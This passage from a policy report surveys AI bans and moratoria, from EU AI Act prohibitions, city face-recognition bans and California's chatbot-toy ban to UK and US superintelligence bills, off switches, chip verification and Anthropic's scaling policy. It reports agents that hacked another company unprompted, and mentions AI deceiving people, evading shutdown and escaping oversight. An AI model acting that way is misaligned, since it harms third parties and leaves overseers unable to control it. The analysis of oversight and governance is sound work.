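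Sharma adds that every prohibition came with fairly open exemptions for police and government. Article 5 is stricter than that, since it gives the police no exception for manipulation or social scoring. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, and a government could try to claim that almost any practice serves that purpose.

AI uses that are not on the list may still be classed as high-risk, which means that sellers and users must meet requirements on testing, data and oversight. Examples are emotion recognition outside work and school, and retrospective face recognition, in which police search recorded footage instead of a live feed. These requirements are the Act's main safeguards, and the Omnibus, which added two bans to the list, also postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027. For systems that public authorities already have by then, the deadline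 is August 2030 unless the design changes significantly.

The legislators defend the exceptions in the Act's preamble, arguing that live identification should be allowed only where it is strictly necessary for a public interest that outweighs the risks, such as finding a kidnapped child. The preamble to the Omnibus justifies narrow drafting on the ground that bans restrict freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, so they have to be "closely tailored". The Act also provides that a system it does not ban but lists as high-risk may still be unlawful under other European or national rules.

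That last reply is legally correct but may not matter much to sales, because a vendor of emotion recognition can tell a border agency that the EU considered the product and chose to regulate it. As written, the police exceptions are easier to defend than the critics allow, because a judge or other authority has to approve each use. In practice, though, the cameras will still be in place if a later government widens the rules. The Act requires member states to report how many requests were decided and with what result, which will give some evidence of how strict the approvals are. If nearly all requests are approved, the safeguard is probably weak.

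### City bans on face recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to forbid its own departments to use face recognition. Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis and others followed. Most of these bans cover only a city's own employees, although Portland, Oregon, also stopped private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public. These laws do well on the first two conditions for an open option, since the councils could refuse and had the authority to do so. Many councils also acted before their police had bought much of the technology.

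San Francisco's definition was at first so broad that it covered even the phones the city issued to its staff. Within months, the city's legislators amended it to allow such devices under certain conditions. The change was harmless, and it shows that a council can define a banned category too broadly at first and correct it without giving up the ban.

The police found it easier to get around the bans than to get them repealed. In May 2024 the Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco had asked other agencies to run at least five facial recognition searches since the ban. The department said none had produced a match. In Austin, Texas, which restricted the technology in 2020, officers had obtained at least 13 searches from the police in a neighbouring suburb. These numbers are small for cities of that size, so the bans probably prevented a great deal of routine use. But they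 include only searches that reporters could find in records, and a department may have kept no records, as was the case in Milwaukee for years.

New Orleans openly weakened its ban in 2022, when the city council let police use face recognition to investigate violent crime. Politico later reviewed nearly a year of police requests and found that most failed to identify anyone and almost all concerned Black suspects. Under the limits the council kept, officers were supposed to submit a still image of a particular suspect to a state centre, where trained staff would run the search.

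In 2025 the Washington Post reported that a private organisation, Project NOLA, had given New Orleans police a way around the city's restrictions. Since early 2023 it had been running live face recognition on more than 200 cameras and sending alerts straight to officers' phones. No city employee had operated the software. The police chief paused the alerts while her department reviewed whether they were lawful. A ban that covers only certain users invites this arrangement, because somebody else can run the system and pass on the results. San Francisco's ban on "access" to face recognition comes closer to preventing it, but police there still made the five requests, so the wording alone was not enough.

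Virginia's ban returned in July 2026 without a new vote, because the accuracy standard that had replaced it expired. In 2019 California put a three-year moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras, but the legislature failed to extend it, so since January 2023 the police have again been free to use the technology there. Both outcomes depended on what would happen if legislators did nothing. Inaction favours refusal when a permission is due to expire and use when a ban is.

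### Autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not apply to military systems. For more than ten years, governments have discussed banning or restricting weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human approval. These discussions have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that later gained a protocol against blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. The category includes some weapons that use no AI, but not remotely piloted drones for which a human chooses each target.

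Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross asks for much the same. Both proposals would allow, subject to regulation, a system that shoots down incoming missiles under human supervision.

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva in November 2026, was their best opportunity so far. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of the year. A group of government experts had agreed on what it might contain, but not on whether it would be binding. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that seven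 countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed starting negotiations on a binding instrument, and that around 100 supported binding rules fairly soon.

The proposal failed because the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, and the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had already forced several formal sessions to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). On 21 November, the members agreed that experts should spend two more years developing an instrument and then recommend whether it should be binding.

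Supporters of a treaty disagreed about how bad this was. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the agreement a significant achievement and says that the way to a binding instrument is "still open; it's not closed". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Human Rights Watch accused governments of putting the problem off. As Nakamitsu says, the members may still choose refusal, but a majority cannot impose it on them, and the same three states can object again in 2028.

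Timing also makes a ban more difficult. Governments outlawed blinding lasers before any army depended on them, whereas weapons with autonomous functions have already raised concern in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. A ban would also be harder to enforce. An inspector can recognise a blinding laser by its design, but whether a drone is lawful could depend on whether an operator or software approves each strike. Anews points out that public information does not always show how far humans took part in a given attack. A state could comply during an inspection and change the software afterwards.

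InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a separate process, because the consensus rule gives every member a veto. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this in 1997, as did supporters of a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. Each treaty won more than 100 members, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. In 2025, five European countries near Russia began to leave the landmine treaty because they feared an attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main producers would therefore restrain its members and perhaps shame other states, but members would be most likely to leave when they felt threatened. Trump and Xi have an unwritten understanding that humans should take part in major military operations, but this falls far short of regulating a weapon's choice of individual targets.

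### Chatbot toys in California

California passed a ban on a much smaller class of systems, toys that contain companion chatbots. SB 867, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, forbids anyone to make or sell these toys from 1 January 2027 until 1 January 2031 (CalMatters, *SB 867*, 2026). A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like answers, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations.

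National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* (2026) explains that under the bill, a toy with a companion chatbot is illegal even if its maker adds content filters, parental controls and time limits, so the maker has to remove the chatbot. This is the clearest ban among the laws discussed here, and it passed the state Senate 39 to 0.

*California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, makes the case for a four-year ban on AI toys. Researchers had found that some of these toys talked in detail about sex, told children where to find matches or knives, and encouraged them to keep playing. Padilla, who wrote the bill, presented the four years as time to write proper safety rules. The sponsor, Children Now (2026), argued that the state should update its rules before letting children have a new class of products.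 But Padilla also said that such toys had already flooded the market, so the ban comes later than its supporters suggest. It is still early compared with other efforts to withhold AI systems, because few families or firms can yet depend on these toys.

The age limit was the hardest part of the definition. The first draft (California State Senate, 2025) covered toys for children aged 12 or under. Legislators raised the limit to under 18, then settled on under 16. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objected that the under-18 version would cover tutoring tools that teach through play. The lower age limit and the final exclusions, such as the one for video game characters that can discuss only the game, reduce this problem but do not remove it.

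Reason Foundation also objected that a temporary ban only postpones the question of safety. That is true of any moratorium, but the new section, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867*, also requires no study or test to help legislators decide in 2030 whether to renew the ban. It contains only the ban and its expiry date. If legislators are too busy or divided to act, the toys will return by default, as face recognition in body cameras did. A clause that kept the ban until the state had adopted a safety standard would have put the burden of acting on those who want the toys back.

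Much of the enforcement would come from private lawsuits. An analysis of an earlier version for the California State Assembly describes a right to sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A single claim would be trivial for a large manufacturer, but shops are likely to stop stocking a product they cannot lawfully sell. That makes this ban much easier to enforce than one on downloadable software.

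A year earlier, in October 2025, Newsom had vetoed a broader bill that would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the company could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. He warned that the bill might amount to a total ban on their use by young people. The toy law succeeded partly because it is narrower. A 12-year-old who can't buy a toy with a chatbot in it may still find a chatbot on a tablet. New York legislators have proposed a five-year moratorium on the same kind of toy, which also wouldn't cover chatbots on tablets.

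### What happens to the capability

None of these bans stops the technology from improving. The preamble to the Omnibus states explicitly that the ban on intimate images should not prevent companies "from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or alter images. The protocol on blinding lasers and most of the city bans work the same way, and for many harms this is reasonable. For example, a person whom the police do not scan gets the full benefit of a ban, however good face recognition has become.

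A ban on a particular use of AI becomes harder to maintain as the technology improves. When New Orleans prohibited face recognition in 2020, its police were giving up searches of still photographs. Soon after the council changed its mind, a local non-profit could afford to scan the streets live. Officials who consider repeal are therefore offered a more tempting product than the one their predecessors refused, and evading the ban takes less money and skill. A council can offset this only by reviewing what the ban's wording covers, as the EU now has to do every year.

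A ban on use also prevents harm only if the harm begins with use, as it does with a police camera or a toy. To prevent developers from losing control of a superintelligence before anyone uses it, a ban would have to define the systems it covers by what they can do and stop work on them before they exist.

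## Bans on developing systems above a capability level

In September 2026 legislators in London and Washington introduced bills that would make it a crime to develop superintelligence. Campaigners had asked for such a law in the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published in October 2025. It called for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". This report calls that a moratorium, since the prohibition would end once both conditions were met. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies most current AI. The statement leaves out who would decide that a consensus exists and how anyone would recognise a superintelligence before building it. Legislators need to define these points more exactly if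 people can be imprisoned for breaking the law.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it with support from a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a ban in Britain as a first step towards an international agreement. The clauses discussed here come from the group's earlier draft, also titled *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, published after the bill was introduced, quotes a central definition that differs from the draft's by one word, with "capability" in place of "capabilities", but other clauses may have changed more.

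The draft defines a superintelligence by what it could do to the state. It is an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Such a system need not be cleverer than people at anything else. This avoids a dispute about how to measure intelligence, but nobody could safely wait to see whether a system met the definition. The draft therefore also regulates three kinds of "precursor":

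- **Resources** are measurable inputs that developers cannot do without. The Home Secretary must list computing power as one. Designated suppliers would keep a register of their customers, the amount each one uses and, as far as they know, its purpose.
- **Skills** are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The four compulsory ones are breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A system has a skill only if it can exercise it without meaningful human direction.
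- **Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The Home Secretary must list automated AI research as one.

Section 7 makes it an offence to develop a superintelligence, or to facilitate its development, intentionally or with reckless disregard of the risk. Facilitating includes work designed to materially improve a precursor skill and work on an accelerant. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could owe £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. After a conviction, the court would order the relevant model weights, data, code and hardware destroyed, including all copies, unless investigators needed them.

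Section 7(3) rules out three defences to a charge of intentional development: that the work was meant to bring benefits, that it followed a code of practice or a self-regulatory commitment, and that it was an adjunct to other research. A company therefore could not defend itself by showing that it had followed its own safety policy.

When the charge is recklessness, a court must consider any extra precautions the developer took, except, under section 8(4), those designed to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than to prevent its development. Filtering hacking manuals out of the training data would count in a developer's favour, but not running the system in a sealed data centre with an off switch. This exception is close to the abolitionist critique because it prevents a company from using safety work as a reason to proceed. It also gives developers less legal reason to prepare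 for a superintelligence that somebody produces by accident. The draft restores a little of that incentive by requiring judges to consider steps to limit or mitigate the risk when sentencing.

A company could not escape the law just by moving its computers abroad, because the offences apply if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work takes place in Britain. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would have to move researchers as well as computers.

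The draft still needs editing. Its penalty for ignoring the compulsory precautions refers to section 13(7), which is about how often the minister reviews them, but the offence is in section 13(9).

The government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. It said a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind, and the government gave the same answer (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A junior technology minister had said in a 2025 written answer that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", and gave the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, the job of building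 evidence about it (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). In October the government was still struggling to agree how far its rules should go (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

The Commons scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said the bill was unlikely to get much further without government support. The Commons has only a few Fridays a year for private members' bills. If time runs out before a bill is debated, a single MP can stop it from advancing that day by calling "Object".

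### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 and 24 September, as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

The sponsors narrowed their definition before they introduced the bill. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". A chatbot that writes, translates and programs about as well as people do might fall under the first wording,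 but the second would cover it only if it outdid people in most domains. Neither wording specifies whether the comparison is with an average adult or with the best expert in each field. Both also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading a shutdown command, launching unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. HK01 also reports that the ban covers owning or funding a banned system.

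The pause would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the same threshold poses systemic risk. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a model above the threshold, or deploy an unreleased one, until the secretary's department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules.

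After the pause, a form of licensing would require developers to submit a plan before starting work and obtain approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. Executives and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, while other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty", under which a company could lose its authorisation to operate, be dissolved and forfeit its assets.

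Some people who build these systems support the bill. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence" (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and wants an enforceable deal with China, did not endorse the bill and asked for "a more measured approach".

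Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original House backer of the bill, called for the party to make a pause and a ban its top priority from its first day in charge. The bill still faces obstacles. Both versions were in committee in early November, and they lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If Congress passes the bill, President Trump can veto it, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. He told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). By superintelligence he meant AI in general, but his Executive Order 14409 rules out the compulsory licensing of new models that the bill would create.

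If the bill did pass, its pause would end when officials finished their work, whereas its ban would last until Congress passed another law. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes accuses headlines of blurring this difference.

### Would a current laboratory be in breach?

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model that can break into computer systems without help, and uses agents based on the model to do part of its own research. The first part is already close to true. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and OpenAI didn't know about it at first, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*.

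| What the company does | British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Goes on selling the model | Lawful, unless the model is itself a superintelligence | The pause allows it; the ban on precursor characteristics may not |
| Fine-tunes the model to make it refuse to hack | Lawful | Forbidden during the pause if the model is above the threshold |
| Trains a better programming model that also turns out to hack better | Depends on the precautions it took | Forbidden during the pause if above the threshold; afterwards needs approval |
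| Lets agents choose and run AI experiments overnight | An offence, with up to life in prison | Probably a banned characteristic |
| Has a researcher approve each experiment first | Probably lawful | Unclear |

To prove that the existing model is a superintelligence under the British draft, a prosecutor would have to show that it could seriously damage national security by overcoming the state's defences. Showing that it can hack one company would not be enough. But the definition includes a system that can merely "circumvent" the police or the intelligence services, so a model able to sabotage a power grid without being caught might qualify, even if it were far from able to take over the country.

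The next training run is a harder case than the existing model. If the company trains the new model to attack computers, it commits the intentional offence even if the result is far from superintelligence. If it wants only a model that programs better, and hacking improves as a side effect, a court would presume a substantial risk and ask whether the company acted reasonably. The company's best evidence would be that it had followed the compulsory precautions. These include identifying harmless abilities that are likely to strengthen a precursor skill. Programming is an obvious example, since knowing how to repair a security hole also helps an attacker exploit it. Depending on how strictly a regulator applied this clause, it could stop most progress in general-purpose models or allow nearly all of it.

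The rule on automated research is more precise. An AI system breaks it by deciding or materially influencing the aims, designs or methods of AI research without a person's approval before each material stage. Under the clause on precursor skills, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" does not count, but the clause on research contains no such words. A laboratory might therefore comply by having one employee approve 200 experiments in an afternoon without reading them.

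By contrast, the American list of precursor characteristics is too broad. Almost any chatbot can deceive humans if a user asks it for a convincing lie, so a literal reading would ban most of the industry. The sponsors probably intend something narrower, because Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and their press release says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But removing a capability usually means modifying the model, which the pause forbids for models above the threshold. An exception for repairs approved by the department would solve this problem, although the department might have nobody to approve them during the pause.

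The two approaches also have different weaknesses. A computing threshold is easy to check, and a developer knows before training whether a run will cross it, but it is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. A definition based on capability addresses the danger directly, but a developer may learn that it has crossed the line only afterwards, which makes a life sentence unfair. The British draft reduces this unfairness with an accident-reporting scheme for developers who took the prescribed measures. It also requires the minister to publish the threat that each set of precautions addresses and the evidence that they restrict no more than necessary, and to review that reasoning at least every six months. These frequent reviews resemble Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit. The bill would work better if it tied the heaviest penalties to breaches of these published rules and used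 the broad definition of superintelligence to determine when the minister may intervene.

### Building an off switch first

A government can prepare to stop AI development before deciding to do so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this approach "Off Switch and Halt". The off switch is the technical, legal and institutional means for monitoring dangerous AI work and shutting it down, and the halt is the later decision to use them. People can agree to build the off switch even if they disagree about whether to halt.

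In the earlier example, releasing at once was worth 40. If tests catch 70 percent of harmful cases and the chance of losing the power to refuse is 60 percent, waiting a year is worth 36, so the government should release at once. An off switch that cut that chance to 20 percent would raise the value of waiting to 50, making it better than releasing at once. The switch would be worth building even if the government expected to approve most systems.

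MIRI has also published a draft international agreement, led by the United States and China, that shows how a halt might work. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold, and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under monitoring. Countries would have to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. At the speed assumed above, the largest cluster exempt from registration would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

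Verification would begin with the chips, because few companies can make advanced ones. Inspectors could count them as they left the factory and record each sale. They could then check a chip's location by sending it a coded signal and timing the reply. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, since no signal travels faster than light. This would expose a chip that someone had moved to another continent, but would not show what the chip was computing.

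The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would later hand over an account of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of it to see whether the account matched the records. They would need to check only a sample of the chips. Suppose a country has registered 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, for a forbidden run. Inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. But the sample includes only registered chips, so the method depends on counting chips at the factory. It would miss chips that a country bought before the counting began or made in a secret factory. Nobody has tried such a system between rival states, and both would have to trust that the records could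 not be forged and did not leak military or commercial secrets.

Sobel proposed a simpler off switch earlier in 2026, as an amendment to a bill on cyber security. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, it would have let the government shut down data centres or AI systems that threatened a catastrophe. Operators would have had to install the equipment needed in advance and hold regular emergency exercises, and could have challenged an order in the High Court. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes the amendment's definition of superintelligence: systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This definition is narrower than the one in the later bill because it requires all three capabilities, as well as autonomy. The government rejected the proposal. In the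 United States, Republicans and Democrats co-sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act in July, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their increasingly autonomous systems. The letter "Pacing the Frontier", also from July 2026, likewise favoured building the ability to stop before deciding whether to use it.

Section 29 of Sobel's draft September bill contains a similar power. The Home Secretary could order a developer to stop work for up to six months if a precursor skill was approaching a dangerous level, even if the developer had broken no rule. Each renewal would require a fresh review and a statement to Parliament. This section may be more useful than the prohibition for keeping refusal available, because it would let the Home Secretary stop a project early without first proving that it would produce a superintelligence.

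However, an off switch can fail. It only stops computers whose location the government knows, so it is of little use against a model that has already copied itself elsewhere. Somebody also has to notice the danger in time, and the Hugging Face attack is a warning that this may not happen. A switch is more dependable for stopping a training run, which occupies a large and visible data centre for weeks, than for stopping a system that has escaped.

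Sanders also tried an indirect approach in March 2026, when he introduced *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would halt construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. It would also stop companies from upgrading existing AI data centres and restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. Officials can find a building site far more easily than a dangerous ability in a model. The halt would continue if Congress did nothing, whereas California's toy ban would expire without further legislation.

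However, the data-centre bill is an imprecise way to withhold superintelligence. A company that already had 100,000 H100 chips could still do a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about three days. A hospital that needed a data centre for a harmless AI system that reads scans might have to wait. The moratorium would slow the growth of computing power and give supporters of an AI law something to bargain with, but it would not stop any laboratory from training its next model.

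### Inspectors and exemptions

Enforcing a ban on superintelligence requires a government to inspect private companies. The British draft would let inspectors enter business premises, copy records and operate a company's AI systems. Inspectors could bar the company from watching the tests, so that it could not train its next model to pass them. They could not enter premises used mainly as dwellings, and officials could use what they learned only to apply the Act or prosecute offences under it. These powers are wide, but other hazardous industries are subject to similar ones, and a frontier laboratory is a large organisation with lawyers to defend it.

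The more serious worry is that enforcement would have to spread to smaller users. Suppose the computing power needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. A run that takes 10²⁵ operations today would need about 4 × 10²² after five years. Sixteen H100 chips could do that in about ten weeks, so inspectors would have to look for equipment that fits in a university cupboard. To keep monitoring confined to large clusters, a government would have to slow research that reduces the computing power needed for training, as MIRI's draft agreement does. This restriction is harder to defend than a limit on data centres, because it forbids people to investigate and publish ideas, which inspectors can't count the way they count chips. A halt that ended within a few years would need much less of this restriction than a permanent one.

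A ban also gives power to whoever can grant exceptions. If a government stopped private laboratories but let its army continue, it could acquire a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. The British draft largely avoids this because its prohibitions bind the Crown, meaning the government. But it gives the Home Secretary wide discretion over what counts as a precursor, which suppliers to monitor and when to suspend a company's work. Parliament would have to approve new precursor skills, but new precursor resources would take effect unless Parliament objected.

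The American bill gives discretion to a secretary whom the president appoints. A president who wanted to end the pause could fill the department with enthusiasts and have them write weak rules. If he refused to staff it, the pause would continue, which is a useful safeguard against neglect. During the pause, companies already selling models would keep their customers, while a newcomer could not release a finished model above the threshold. Congress could limit these effects by writing minimum safety standards into the bill and requiring the secretary to explain every approval in public. Someone would still have to decide which systems are dangerous, but without a ban the developers make that decision themselves.

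### The cost of acting alone

If only one country bans superintelligence, it loses any benefits its laboratories might have produced and remains exposed to superintelligence built elsewhere. Britain would gain little direct protection from acting alone, because most of the leading laboratories are American. An American ban would stop more of the work but leave Chinese laboratories free to continue. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, concedes that a national law does not solve the problem of development abroad and that only international agreements can.

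Both bills therefore require their governments to seek a treaty. The British draft would oblige the Home Secretary to hold at least two ministerial meetings a year and to report annually on the negotiations. Sobel wants AI safety to form part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A country that has already accepted a ban can argue for one more credibly than a country that is still racing, but it has less to offer in negotiations because it has already given up its own programme. Britain has few frontier laboratories, so it would lose less by going first than the United States would.

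Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, but some industry leaders say they would accept a pause with one. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, said a month later that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" a slowdown that other countries joined. A legislature could act on these statements by passing the monitoring and shutdown powers now and having the ban take effect once named countries had adopted an equivalent one and inspectors could verify it. Neither bill does this. A conditional ban would put the United States at less of a disadvantage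 if rivals refused to join, but it would leave the danger in place while they decided, and any one of the named countries could keep the ban from ever taking effect.

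## Developers' own promises to stop

Neither bill has become law, so the companies that build the most capable AI systems still decide whether to stop. Several have promised to stop under stated conditions in their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie dangerous capability levels to safeguards or to stopping. Most of these promises are conditional pauses, and their value depends on who judges whether the condition is met and who can change it.

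### How a frontier safety framework works

In a typical framework, the developer names a dangerous capability, chooses a test for it, and lists the safeguards that a model with that capability needs. It also says what it will do if the safeguards are not ready, which is the part that matters most here.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023 (Anthropic 2023). It based the policy loosely on the American safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and put its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk that somebody would deliberately cause a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before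 training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to make the weights hard for criminals to steal. Before it released one, experts had to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from the model.

Training can carry a model past a threshold between two tests. Anthropic therefore promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in method. It also aimed to set a warning threshold low enough that a model reaching it would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model just below the warning threshold at one test would have four times the effective compute by the next, which is still a third less than the dangerous amount. If it had crossed the warning threshold by then and the safeguards were missing, Anthropic would pause training. If the model had already passed the next level despite this margin,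 staff would lock down the weights and executives would consider deleting them.

Anthropic found in a review of its first year that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. The October 2024 version dropped the figure. It also doubled the maximum time between full assessments to six months, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

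When Anthropic introduced the policy in 2023, it wrote that "our goal is not to prohibit development" of more dangerous models but to make them safe to use. It included the stopping clause in case safety work fell behind.

Other developers made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government announced that 16 companies had committed to "not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated", and its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists them. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More joined by February 2025.

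The Seoul promise goes further on paper than most of the laws on particular uses, since it covers development and includes companies from six countries, but it is voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its safeguards keep the risk below them, so a company that wants to continue can conclude that its safeguards are sufficient. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was not among the original 16 signatories.

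### How Anthropic's pledge changed

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to let customers keep using the models they already had during one. It also said that even if other companies' language models might pose a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

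In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission on British government proposals, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In May 2025, version 2.2 still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

By then the exception had become broader. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces it through the versions. In the first version, the exception applied only if a competitor was a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe. From the second version on, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

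Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development and deployment in two cases, both of which concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress:

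- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

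Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model and has two close competitors, one careful and one careless. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because the careless competitor cannot show that its risks are contained. Anthropic has therefore promised to delay only when it is clearly ahead or when all its close competitors are careful, and not when it is in a close race with a careless one, which is when people would most want somebody to stop.

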